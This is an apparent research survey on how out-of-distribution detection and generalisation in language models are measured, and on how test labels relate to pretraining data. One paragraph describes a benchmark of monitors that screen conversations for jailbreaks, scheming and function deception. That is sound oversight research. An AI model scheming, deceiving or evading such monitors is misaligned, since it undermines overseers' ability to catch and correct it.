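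| ID set | AUROC, 7B model | AUROC, 65B model | FPR95, 7B | FPR95, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0% | 0% |
| Half of the banking requests | 0.891 | 0.956 | 58.7% | 20.0% |
| Half of the travel requests | 0.887 | 0.976 | 73.8% | 7.6% |

Liu, Zhan and colleagues concluded that large language models are "natural far-OOD detectors" and that cosine distance works better than other scores. The second claim needs qualification because, without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance did about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.991 and 1.000 for the 65B model in the far tests and 0.951 and 0.959 in the near ones. Cosine distance had a clear advantage when labelled examples were scarce. In one test with a single example per class, it had an AUROC of 0.954 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.5, probably because one cannot estimate a covariance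 matrix from so few examples.

The researchers say cosine distance works well because LLaMA's embeddings point in more varied directions than those of older models such as BERT. The older models tend to place all their embeddings in a narrow cone, so the angle between any two texts is small and carries little information.

These tests labeled data "ID" or "OOD" without reference to LLaMA's pretraining data. SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, was the ID set in one test and part of the OOD data in another, although the model's training had not changed. Both tests gave nearly perfect results. The scores must therefore measure similarity to the examples the researchers supplied. They do not show whether LLaMA had seen film reviews before.

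The far tests were also easy. According to the paper, RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, had already achieved near-perfect results on such tests without fine-tuning. The near tests are more informative because the two groups of banking requests share a subject and a format. But these tests still measure whether a model represents the difference between two kinds of request, which it may do best when it has seen many examples of both. The improvement from 7B to 65B is consistent with this.

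Later descriptions of this research use the term the same way. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a method that fine-tunes a pretrained model on ID data and relies on the model's "extensive prior knowledge about OOD data". This makes sense if OOD means outside the fine-tuning data, but it would be a contradiction if OOD meant unfamiliar to the pretrained model.

### Embedding trajectories in mathematics

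Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for a detector that works when a model's outputs are short mathematical answers. Distances between output embeddings work poorly for this because unrelated problems can have the same answer. Adding 1 and 3 gives 4, and so does integrating x from 1 to 3. Answers also use very few distinct tokens. About 99% of the answer tokens in the paper's mathematical datasets were repeats, compared with about 65% in translation and summarization.

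Their detector therefore follows the text's embedding from layer to layer. If f(y_l) is the Mahalanobis distance of the average embedding at layer l from the ID embeddings at that layer, the score for a model with L layers is

S = (1/L) × Σ |f(y_l) − f(y_{l−1})|

As a simplified example, suppose a text's distances at five successive layers are 10, 12, 12, 13 and 12. The changes between layers are 2, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1. If a second text's distances are 10, 15, 9, 16 and 10, the average change is 6, so it looks more unusual even though both texts start at the same distance. In Llama 2, the embeddings of ID problems settled a few layers after layer 20 of 32, while those of OOD problems kept moving.

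The ID data were 600 simple word problems from a dataset called MultiArith. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 (7B) and the older GPT-2 XL on 360 of these and kept 240 for testing. The far OOD set was MATH, with harder problems in algebra, geometry and other fields. The near OOD sets were five other collections of word problems. For Llama 2, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.988 on the far sets and 0.926 on the near ones, while the best older method reached 0.856 and 0.603. (Wang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID problems that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. It was 5.2% on the far sets and 28.4% on the near ones.)

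Here "ID" had a clear meaning, because the researchers chose the 360 fine-tuning problems themselves. But they also wanted the OOD problems to differ from the pretraining data. For GPT-2 XL, they argued that the problems did differ, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and MATH and GSM8K (one of the near sets) didn't appear until 2021. This is a good argument for those two, but some of the other near sets, such as AddSub from 2014, are older than GPT-2.

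Dates could not show whether a dataset was OOD for Llama 2, whose training data are closed. Wang and colleagues cited other research that had found no leakage of MATH or GSM8K. They then switched criteria and counted a dataset as OOD if it was beyond the base model's capability. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 solved 13 of 395 problems from AddSub, 8 of 1,000 from SVAMP, another near set, and none of the 1,318 from GSM8K.

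This definition relies on the model's failures, which are weak evidence that the problems were unfamiliar. One of the near-set problems asks how many bottle caps Pamela has left if she starts with 30 and Jean takes 26 away. A corpus as large as Llama 2's surely contains many such subtractions. The low scores may partly reflect the format of the test, since a base model is trained to continue text and may not answer a bare question in the expected form. The accuracy figures also omit MultiArith, the source of the ID problems. Llama 2 may have done just as badly on those problems before fine-tuning, which would have made them OOD by the same criterion.

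The paper also shows how much a result can depend on which dataset is called ID. In another experiment, the researchers applied the Mahalanobis distance to embeddings of MATH problems. The AUROC was 0.638 with algebra as ID and geometry as OOD, and 0.857 with the roles reversed. The embeddings came from a separate model, so neither figure depends on what Llama 2 or GPT-2 was trained on.

In one example, the cosine similarity of such embeddings was higher between "2+3+4=?" and a product of powers of x and y (0.83) than between "2+3+4=?" and "8-0+9=?" (0.65). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of shared tokens. A detector based on these embeddings would judge the harder problem, the product of powers, to be more familiar because of how it is written.

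### Pythia and the Pile

In 2026, Hofmann and colleagues came closer to testing whether text is OOD relative to a pretraining corpus. They used Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, and treated the Pile as the ID data. Their five OOD sets were posts from the message board 4chan, annual reports that public companies filed between 1993 and 2020, articles about long COVID, clinical notes from hospitals, and tweets. The table shows the AUROC of three detectors.

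| OOD set | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Long COVID articles | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Twitter | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

Perplexity separated tweets from the Pile almost perfectly but did slightly worse than guessing on annual reports. These results show that perplexity can detect some kinds of OOD text and not others only if all five sets are OOD to a similar degree. Hofmann and colleagues do not report searching the Pile for the supposed OOD texts, although this was possible because the dataset is open.

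The labels are probably not equally good. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), everything in the Pile dates from before 1 September 2020. People only began to speak of long COVID in 2020, so most articles about it must be missing. But the Pile contains many medical papers from PubMed Central and abstracts from PubMed, so the genre is well represented even if the disease is not. The clinical notes come from a database open only to approved researchers, so they are very unlikely to be in the Pile. Most of the annual reports were public before the cut-off, so some of them, or passages from them, may well be among the web pages the Pile took from Common Crawl.

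The perplexity score of 0.483 on annual reports could have two explanations. If the Pile contains many of these reports or similar ones, perplexity correctly scored them as familiar and the labels were wrong. If the Pile does not, perplexity failed, perhaps because annual reports are full of standard legal and accounting phrases that are easy to predict.

AP-OOD scored 0.681 on the same reports. If wrong labels were the only problem and the formula's assumption held, even a perfect detector could reach that score only if c + d were at most 0.64. At least a third of the reports would then be truly OOD, and perplexity would have failed to detect them. Alternatively, nearly all the reports could be ID, and AP-OOD could be responding to their genre, as the rule that looks for hashtags does. AP-OOD is the better detector of unfamiliar text if the first explanation is right, and perplexity is better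 if the second is. We can't tell which is right from the AUROCs alone, but we might be able to by searching the Pile.

The result for tweets is also ambiguous. A model usually predicts the first words of a text badly because it has little context, and those words make up much of a tweet. Even an ordinary tweet can therefore have high perplexity. Comparing the tweets with Pile texts cut to the same length would show how much of the 0.992 is due to length.

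The Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing on 4chan posts, which it usually rated as more typical of the Pile than actual Pile texts. The Pile's breadth may be responsible. Its texts range from code to medical papers, and the detector compares each input with their mean. A forum post may lie closer to that mean than a page of code, even if the Pile contains much more code than forum posts.

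AUROC also hides some poor results. AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.880 on 4chan, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of the Pile, it also accepted 88% of the 4chan posts. On annual reports, AP-OOD accepted 91% and perplexity accepted 87%, although AP-OOD had the higher AUROC. So which detector looks better on the reports depends on the metric as well as the labels.

### Why large models are harder to test

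Hofmann and colleagues present the Pythia experiment as evidence that AP-OOD can be applied to the type of model behind modern chatbots. They name three further obstacles to using OOD detection on large language models.

When the training data are proprietary, nobody outside the company can draw a held-out in-distribution sample or use one to set a threshold that accepts 95% of the training distribution. A researcher can substitute a public corpus and set the threshold to accept 95% of that, but the same threshold could accept a very different share of the model's own training distribution.

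The breadth of the training data is a separate obstacle, which would remain even if developers published all of it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that OOD data are hard to find for either training or evaluation. Any public dataset chosen as OOD may be largely ID for a model trained on much of the web, which would put c close to 1 and an ideal detector's measured AUROC close to 0.5. A detector that scores 0.95 on such a test must be responding to some difference between the datasets other than whether a text is ID or OOD.

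Their third obstacle is that training in several phases makes p_ID ambiguous. If a researcher labels web pages ID and chat requests OOD, the labels may be roughly right for a base model but wrong for a chatbot built from it. The detector may give each text a similar score in both models, but the AUROC computed with the correct labels is different.

Hofmann and colleagues also doubt how far results on a few datasets show a general ability to detect OOD inputs, since most plausible OOD inputs remain untested. The same problem arises with small models such as Pythia, on which perplexity's AUROC is 0.992 when Twitter is the only OOD set and 0.483 when annual reports are. A researcher who tests only one set could conclude that perplexity detects OOD inputs almost perfectly or no better than chance.

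### Validating a detector for a declared application

A developer can avoid most of these problems by making a narrower claim. For example, a bank with a reference set of in-scope requests for its assistant can hold some back and have staff label a sample of other customer messages. Both c and d are then error rates in the bank's own labelling, which a second person can estimate by checking a few hundred examples. The contents of the pretraining corpus don't affect whether these labels are right.

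The LLaMA study's results are more useful under this interpretation. The 65B model's AUROC of 0.956 without fine-tuning is encouraging for a bank that supports only some types of request. Liu, Zhan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the in-distribution requests greatly improved detection in the near tests.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) shows how researchers can check such labels. It tests monitors, which are models that screen conversations for misbehaviour, on kinds of misbehaviour meant to be missing from their training data. The researchers described the property that made each test set OOD and had a language model judge which conversations matched the description. At least 98% of the conversations matched in four of the test sets, which covered jailbreaks, scheming and two forms of function deception. No description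 matched more than 4% of the conversations in either the monitor's training data or a second set of fine-tuning data.

The researchers attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. They also checked that length and complexity alone did not distinguish the OOD conversations, which addresses the problem of the hashtag rule. The figures apply only to these two sets of training data. The underlying models may still have been pretrained on text about jailbreaks, but the test does not depend on its absence.

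A detector may not be useful even when the application is declared. Suppose 1% of the bank's requests are out of scope and the detector performs like LLaMA 65B on banking requests, with an FPR95 of 20%. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags 80 of the 100 that are out of scope. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 requests, so 86% of its warnings are false alarms. The AUROC of 0.956 does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common out-of-scope requests are.

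If the detector is meant to prevent errors, the developer also has to measure them. Wang and colleagues compared their trajectory score with whether Llama 2's answers were correct. The rank correlation was only about 0.15 on the far sets, where the same score separated ID from OOD problems almost perfectly. They note that the models solved few of the problems, which makes the correlations less reliable. The older methods did even worse. A bank could not infer from an AUROC of 0.988 that the flagged answers were the wrong ones.

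The validation also applies only to the kinds of message in the test. A detector tuned on questions about gardening and football may miss a request for tax advice, which resembles banking more closely. New types of request will arrive after the launch, so the bank would need to label a fresh sample periodically. If it switched to another base model, it could keep its labelled requests but would have to recalibrate the detector and repeat the test, because the new model would have different embeddings.

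## How can test inputs be found that a closed model has probably not seen?

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data can still choose test inputs that are unlikely to be in it. They can use questions about events after the training cut-off date, unpublished texts, or tasks with altered rules. They can also study another model whose training data they know and argue that the closed model is similar. The table compares these designs.

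| Design | What it assumes | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material from after the cut-off | The stated cut-off is right and the model cannot search the web | How the model handles facts it has not seen | The questions may closely resemble older ones |
| Unpublished texts | No copy has reached the developer | How the model handles these particular texts | Published texts may have the same content |
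| Altered or invented rules | The new task is as hard as the familiar one | Whether a skill depends on familiar conditions | The new task may be harder, or less rare than it looks |
| A model trained from scratch | The closed model would react in the same way | What a known gap in the training data does to a model | The closed model had far more varied training |
| A search of open corpora | The closed corpus resembles the open ones | Whether a kind of text is common in training data | Closed corpora may contain material that the open ones lack |

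### Questions about events after the cut-off

RealTime QA is a periodically updated collection of questions about current events. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an early set of trustworthiness tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used it to test what these models do when they lack the relevant knowledge. GPT-4 refused more often than GPT-3.5 and was more accurate when it answered. It still made up some answers and was less accurate than on questions within its knowledge.

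*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) uses a newer version of this test to study reasoning models. It compares questions from 2023 with questions from 6 August to the end of 2025, after the cut-offs of all the models tested. The models must write an exact answer, so they cannot guess from a list of options as they could in the earlier test. The researchers expect lower accuracy and more refusals on the 2025 questions, because a model that recognizes the limits of its knowledge should decline to answer.

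Lower accuracy on the newer questions could also mean that they are harder. One way to check is to give both sets to a later model whose training covers 2025. Suppose the older model correctly answers 70% of the 2023 questions and 15% of the 2025 questions, while the later model correctly answers 72% and 68%. The two sets are then about equally hard for a model trained on reports from both years, so most of the older model's 55-point drop comes from missing information.

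The cut-off could still be right despite the older model's 15%, because some questions about recent events have answers that were already true before the cut-off. For example, the chair of the US Federal Reserve was the same person in September 2025 as in 2023.

A recent question can also be of a familiar kind. For example, a new programming contest problem may require the same algorithm as earlier ones, as did most of the CodeForces matches that Spiesberger and colleagues classified. A post-cut-off problem would therefore be a poor test of whether a model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem. Post-cut-off questions are better suited to testing whether a model admits that it does not know a recent fact.

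The test also becomes less useful as newer models train on later text. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) noted in *LUNA*, a framework for detecting abnormal behaviour in language models, that researchers were collecting OOD data from after a date such as 2022 because ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021. They warned that such benchmarks could soon be out of date as models evolved. Any recent model has probably trained on text from 2022, and the 2025 questions will become obsolete in the same way. A developer may also update the model behind an unchanged product name, or let it search the web. A tester therefore needs to record the exact version, turn off search and check the cut-off again before reusing the questions.

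Song and colleagues avoided the problem of dates by following *DecodingTrust* and using sentences from film reviews rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, also uses 9,592 of the *DecodingTrust* sentences to measure out-of-distribution robustness. Some of the changes replace "do" with "doth", while others add misspellings and extra spaces.

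These sentences are OOD relative to ordinary film reviews, but probably not relative to a web corpus, which contains plenty of Shakespeare and typos. The sentences have also been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on them. Even if every style is familiar, style changes can show whether a model's accuracy depends on how a sentence is worded.

### Texts that nobody has published

In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) wanted to test models on history absent from their training data. They wrote timelines of little-known people's lives, removed one event from each and asked models to reconstruct it. If the training data covered the person, a model could reproduce the event from memory.

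Their source was the Black Writing and Thought Collection, an archive of 20,686 documents from the early 1700s to modern times. The paper introduces the collection as a corpus of unpublished texts, but its description of the data says that much of the material had already appeared in print. A sizable part, including interviews and trial transcripts, had not circulated widely.

The researchers therefore checked the archive against OLMo 2's published training data. They split every document into sentences and searched the entire training set for exact copies of each one. They labelled a document "seen" if its sentences had at least 100 matches in total. This flagged 4,499 documents, just over a fifth of the archive. These tended to be long and contained about half of the archive's text.

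The threshold of 100 matches can cause errors in both directions. A document that includes the sentence "Thank you very much" counts as seen if that sentence occurs in 100 training texts, even if the rest of the document is new. The more worrying error is that a document could count as unseen even if the training data contains a complete copy of it. The documents labelled "unseen" average about 1,900 tokens, or roughly 95 sentences at 20 tokens each, so a complete copy of one could produce only 95 matches. Measuring the share of a document's sentences that have a match would avoid the second error.

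Sui and colleagues tested their labels by giving OLMo 2 the first 20 sentences of 1,000 documents and comparing its continuations with the real ones. As expected, the average similarity was higher for seen documents (0.301) than for unseen ones (0.278). The difference was statistically robust but small, and other differences between the two groups, such as how conventional the writing was, could have contributed to it.

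The researchers removed every document labelled "seen", as well as folktales and stories. They also searched OLMo 2's training data for people's names, because a model might know of a person from other texts. They kept people whose names had fewer than 100 matches, then removed those the documents mentioned only trivially. This left 156 people.

The paper limits its main experiments to OLMo 2 because the same search was not possible for a closed model, and it describes membership inference as too unreliable to replace that search. It also includes closed models for comparison but describes them as unaudited. GPT-5-chat did best overall, with a top score of 59.7%. We cannot tell how much of its lead came from better inference rather than from training on some of the documents.

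Even a text that has never left its owner's computer, such as the minutes of a private meeting, may resemble thousands of published ones. Sending the text to a closed model also gives the developer a copy, which it may use to train a later version if the terms of service allow.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A tester can change the rules of a familiar task instead of looking for a new text. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call the altered versions "counterfactual tasks". In base 10, for example, 34 + 25 = 59. In base 9, 4 + 5 makes one group of nine with nothing left over, so we write 0 and carry 1, which gives 34 + 25 = 60. The procedure for addition is the same in both bases, so someone who understands it can solve the base-9 problem, but someone who has only memorized base-10 sums will get it wrong.

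The researchers created 11 such tasks. Among other things, they asked models to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a guitar with altered tuning, and run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2.

The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but substantially worse than on the normal ones. In arithmetic, some models' scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in two-digit addition but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16. The models date from 2023 and current ones may do much better, but the design can still help to interpret a new model's results.

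Wu and colleagues only needed the altered rules to be less common in the training data than the normal ones, so they did not try to guarantee that the altered rules were absent. Base 9 is not a new idea, and some musicians retune their guitars, so the models may have seen some of these rules in training. If they did, the performance gap for truly unseen rules might be even larger.

### When a harder task looks unfamiliar

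A model may do badly on an altered task because it has seldom seen the new rule. It may also do badly because it has misunderstood the rule or because the task has become harder, and neither of these indicates how familiar the rule was.

Wu and colleagues checked whether a model had misunderstood a rule by also asking it a much simpler question about that rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18, for example, is 20, because base 9 has no digit 9. GPT-4 usually answered these simpler questions correctly, so misunderstanding cannot explain most of its errors.

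A comprehension check does not show that two tasks are equally hard. Base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average than base-10 sums, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. We can separate difficulty from familiarity by comparing two altered tasks where the harder one should also be more familiar, and the arithmetic experiment happens to include such pairs. Base 8 should be harder than base 9 because its sums are longer on average, and base 16 should be harder than base 11 because it needs six extra symbols instead of one. But programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which is good evidence that familiarity mattered.

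A dispute about analogies shows what can happen without such a control. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve analogies between strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) argued that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in training. Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet and sometimes required a jump of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did worse on these problems, and GPT-4 later did too.

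One shuffled alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b. With a jump of two, "x y l k" becomes "x y l b". To solve this, a model has to recognize the analogy and also find k in the list and count forward two places. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that this counting could explain the failures.

They tested their explanation by giving GPT-4 the same kind of problem and letting it write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions. GPT-4 then did about as well as people, but had done significantly worse without code. People also found jumps of two harder than jumps of one, so at least part of GPT-4's drop in performance came from the problems being harder.

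The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count. The prompt for the version without code told it to give only the answer, while the version with code was free to reason at length and usually did, which alone could have helped. The researchers also regenerated responses in which the version with code declined to answer, and they tested it on only 120 problems, versus 600 for the other. The result shows that the shuffled alphabet did not make these analogies impossible for GPT-4, but it does not show that counting was the only obstacle.

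A more direct control would be to ask the model only which letter comes two places after k in the shuffled alphabet, with the same prompt instructions and without code. If the model often fails this, its failures on the analogies are weak evidence about its ability to see analogies. If it nearly always succeeds but still fails the analogies, trouble with counting is a less likely explanation. Testing jumps of two in the ordinary alphabet would show how much the longer jump matters by itself.

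### Models trained from scratch on known data

Later tests have altered existing problems in smaller ways, for instance by adding an irrelevant phrase to a mathematics question. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, cite several in which such changes lowered models' scores. However, they argue that real models make it hard to isolate the cause, partly because test problems may have leaked into the training data. They therefore trained their own models on artificial data, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. (The experiment with misspelt children's stories used the same approach.)

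They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each problem starts with a string of two to six letters. The model applies one or more operations to the string and writes the result after each one. The main operations are "rotate", which replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and "shift", which moves the first letter to the end. Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and shifting that gives CCYRN.

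When the test used the same combination of operations as the training data, the models got the whole chain right every time. Models trained only on rotating twice got 0% right when asked to rotate and shift, or to shift twice. Even after training on three of the four possible pairs, models got only 0.01% right on the fourth.

The next table separates the intermediate steps from the final answers.

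| Training data | Test | Steps correct | Answer correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other three pairs | Shift twice | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| The other three pairs | Rotate twice | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, then shift | Shift, then rotate | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shift, then rotate | Rotate, then shift | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the last two rows, the models always gave the right answer to a combination they had never trained on. They seem to have ignored the instruction and applied the operations in the order they knew, which gives the same result. Shifting APPLE first gives PPLEA, and rotating that also gives CCYRN. An evaluator would report perfect generalization from the answers alone, but none after checking the whole chain. An outsider testing a closed model may see only the answers if the developer hides the reasoning.

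The models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often because they added or removed letters to restore the familiar length. Inserting a random token into the problem reduced accuracy too. But the models quickly learned a new combination when it made up only about 1.5 in 10,000 fine-tuning examples. If web-trained models learn as easily, success on a rare task would be weak evidence that they had never seen it, since a corpus of trillions of tokens can contain many examples of a rare task.

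Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem about the expected error on test data:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible error on one example, n is the number of training examples, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of examples. Δ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common.

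The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, so it does not imply that models must fail when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least B, which no error can exceed. Every test on a new combination of operations has Δ = 1, so the theorem would still hold if the models had solved all of these tests.

This distance is also a poor measure of familiarity for a web-trained model. If school mathematics problems make up 0.1% of a corpus and 100% of a test, Δ is at least 0.999, even though the corpus may contain millions of such problems. By this measure, almost any test on a single subject is far from the training distribution.

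To check whether their results hold beyond small models, Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the artificial data. They report similar patterns in all of them. This makes it less likely that the failures occur only in tiny models, though the largest closed models are probably much bigger than any of these.

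The narrowness of the training data is a more serious problem than the size of the models. When a model is trained only on four-letter strings, nothing in its training favors a rule that also works for five letters. A web-trained model has seen texts of every length and a huge variety of operations, so its training favors general rules more strongly. Huang and colleagues found that larger models learned rare, complex tasks that smaller ones did not, but an experiment with two main operations is unlikely to reveal this advantage.

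Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen does not fully answer this objection. Both had varied pretraining, but fine-tuning on a narrow task may have taught them to repeat one pattern. Their pretraining data probably also included rotation by 13, a common cipher online. The tests were therefore OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, but not necessarily relative to everything the models had seen. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may miss much of the richness of natural language, and that they cannot measure how far a test is from a commercial model's training data.

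The experiments are good evidence that a model can write fluent steps without having learned the rule behind them. They do not show how often a particular closed model does this. Finding out would require testing that model, for example with altered rules and matched controls.

### From open models to closed ones

Researchers can also search the training data of many open models and infer that closed models were probably trained on similar data. Lin and colleagues did this to support their claim that OODBench, their collection of hard-to-recognize objects in photographs, is OOD for vision-language models in general.

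They surveyed 93 models and kept 50. They excluded models with private or incompletely documented training data, because nobody could check it. They also excluded models not trained on COCO, the public photograph collection that supplies part of OODBench, because their overlap with COCO would be zero by definition.

The benchmark uses COCO's validation photographs, while most models train on its training photographs. The researchers therefore applied their selection method to the training photographs and looked for overlap there. A statistical comparison found the two selections very similar. Each item pairs a photograph with an object in it, such as a kitchen scene and a half-hidden spoon. An item counted as overlap if any description of the photograph in a model's training data mentioned the object.

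The overlap could be confidently put at no more than 5% for 49 of the 50 models. This implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 89–90% of comparable open models would pass the same test. The result depends heavily on the limit. When it was set at 2%, only 27 of the 50 models passed, and the inferred minimum share fell to about 39%.

The calculation treats the 50 models as independent draws from a larger population, but they belong to only 14 families, and 19 are from the InternVL series. Models in the same family often share much of their training data. If we counted each family once and all 14 passed, the guaranteed share would be about 77% instead of 89%.

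The low overlap shows that the models had seldom learned about these objects from these photographs, but such objects could still have been common in their training data. If nobody mentioned the spoon when describing that kitchen, for example, the item does not count as overlap, even if the model trained on thousands of other photographs of half-hidden spoons.

The inference from open to closed models is weaker still, because Lin and colleagues had to exclude models trained on private data, which is what makes a model closed. A closed developer may have licensed photographs, bought detailed descriptions or generated its own. COCO also comes with labels for the objects in each photograph. If a developer turned these labels into questions such as "Is there a spoon in this picture?", the overlap between its training data and the benchmark's COCO items could be close to 100%. A closed model that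 had never trained on COCO might have almost no overlap, and we cannot determine from the 50 open models which is the case.

The researchers tried to bridge this gap by comparing how much accuracy the models lost on the supposed OOD items. They judged the losses of GPT-4o and Gemini equivalent to the average loss of two open InternVL models. However, they counted losses as equivalent if they differed by less than the usual variation among open models, about 7 percentage points for accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy loss differed from the average by 4.7 to 6.1 points. Its precision loss differed by 7.7 to 9.6 points, only just within the limit for precision. Models with different training data could also have similar losses, because the objects are hard to recognize anyway.

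Open corpora are better evidence of what closed models have seen than of what they have not. If a text occurs on hundreds of public websites and in several open corpora, a closed model's developer that collects web pages has probably collected it too. But if a text is missing from every open corpus, the developer may still have obtained it from a licensed archive, a user or a supplier of training examples. Testers can therefore search OLMo's data to reject inputs that are probably familiar to a closed model, but not to prove that an input is new to it.

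### Choosing a design for one claim

Suppose a freight company wants to use a closed model to calculate delivery charges from a price list and a description of a shipment. The company wants to know whether this version of the model can apply a price list that was not in its training data as accurately as a well-known one.

The company's best choice is to invent price lists, because it can then calculate how unlikely the model is to have seen them. Many lists from after the cut-off would repeat older prices, and customers may have posted the company's own unpublished lists online. If the company trained a small model from scratch, it would learn little about the version it plans to buy.

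A test can use price lists with ten weight bands, each price drawn at random from 1,000 possible values, which allows 10³⁰ different lists. Even if a corpus of 10 trillion tokens had a price list starting at every token, the chance that it contained a given random list would be at most 10¹³ / 10³⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁷. The tester therefore doesn't need to search the corpus or trust a cut-off date.

In this hypothetical example, the company turns off web search, records the model version and asks 1,000 questions about invented lists and 1,000 about a postal price list that many websites reproduce. Each prompt includes the relevant list. The model correctly answers 95% of the questions about the postal list and 88% of those about the invented lists, a difference too large to be due to chance.

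The company checks whether one set of sums is harder before it attributes the gap to unfamiliarity. It asks the model to add up the same prices without any list or weights. The model gets 98% of the postal sums right and 91% of the others, the same 7-point gap as before. The postal sums are easier because all the postal prices end in 0 or 5.

The company then draws new random prices that also end in 0 or 5. This leaves 200 possible values for each price and about 10²³ possible lists, so a match in the corpus is still extremely unlikely. The model now gets 94% right, compared with 95% for the postal list. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 3 points, so any loss of accuracy from using an unseen list is probably small.

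This supports the claim for price lists of this form, but it does not show that the model can apply unfamiliar kinds of rule, because lists of prices by weight are common on the web. To test that, the company would have to change how charges work, for example by making the price depend on the order in which parcels enter the van. It would also have to test the model on a familiar rule of equal difficulty and compare the results. The company could search an open corpus to see whether the new rule is already common, but even if it found nothing, the rule might still be common in the closed model's training data.
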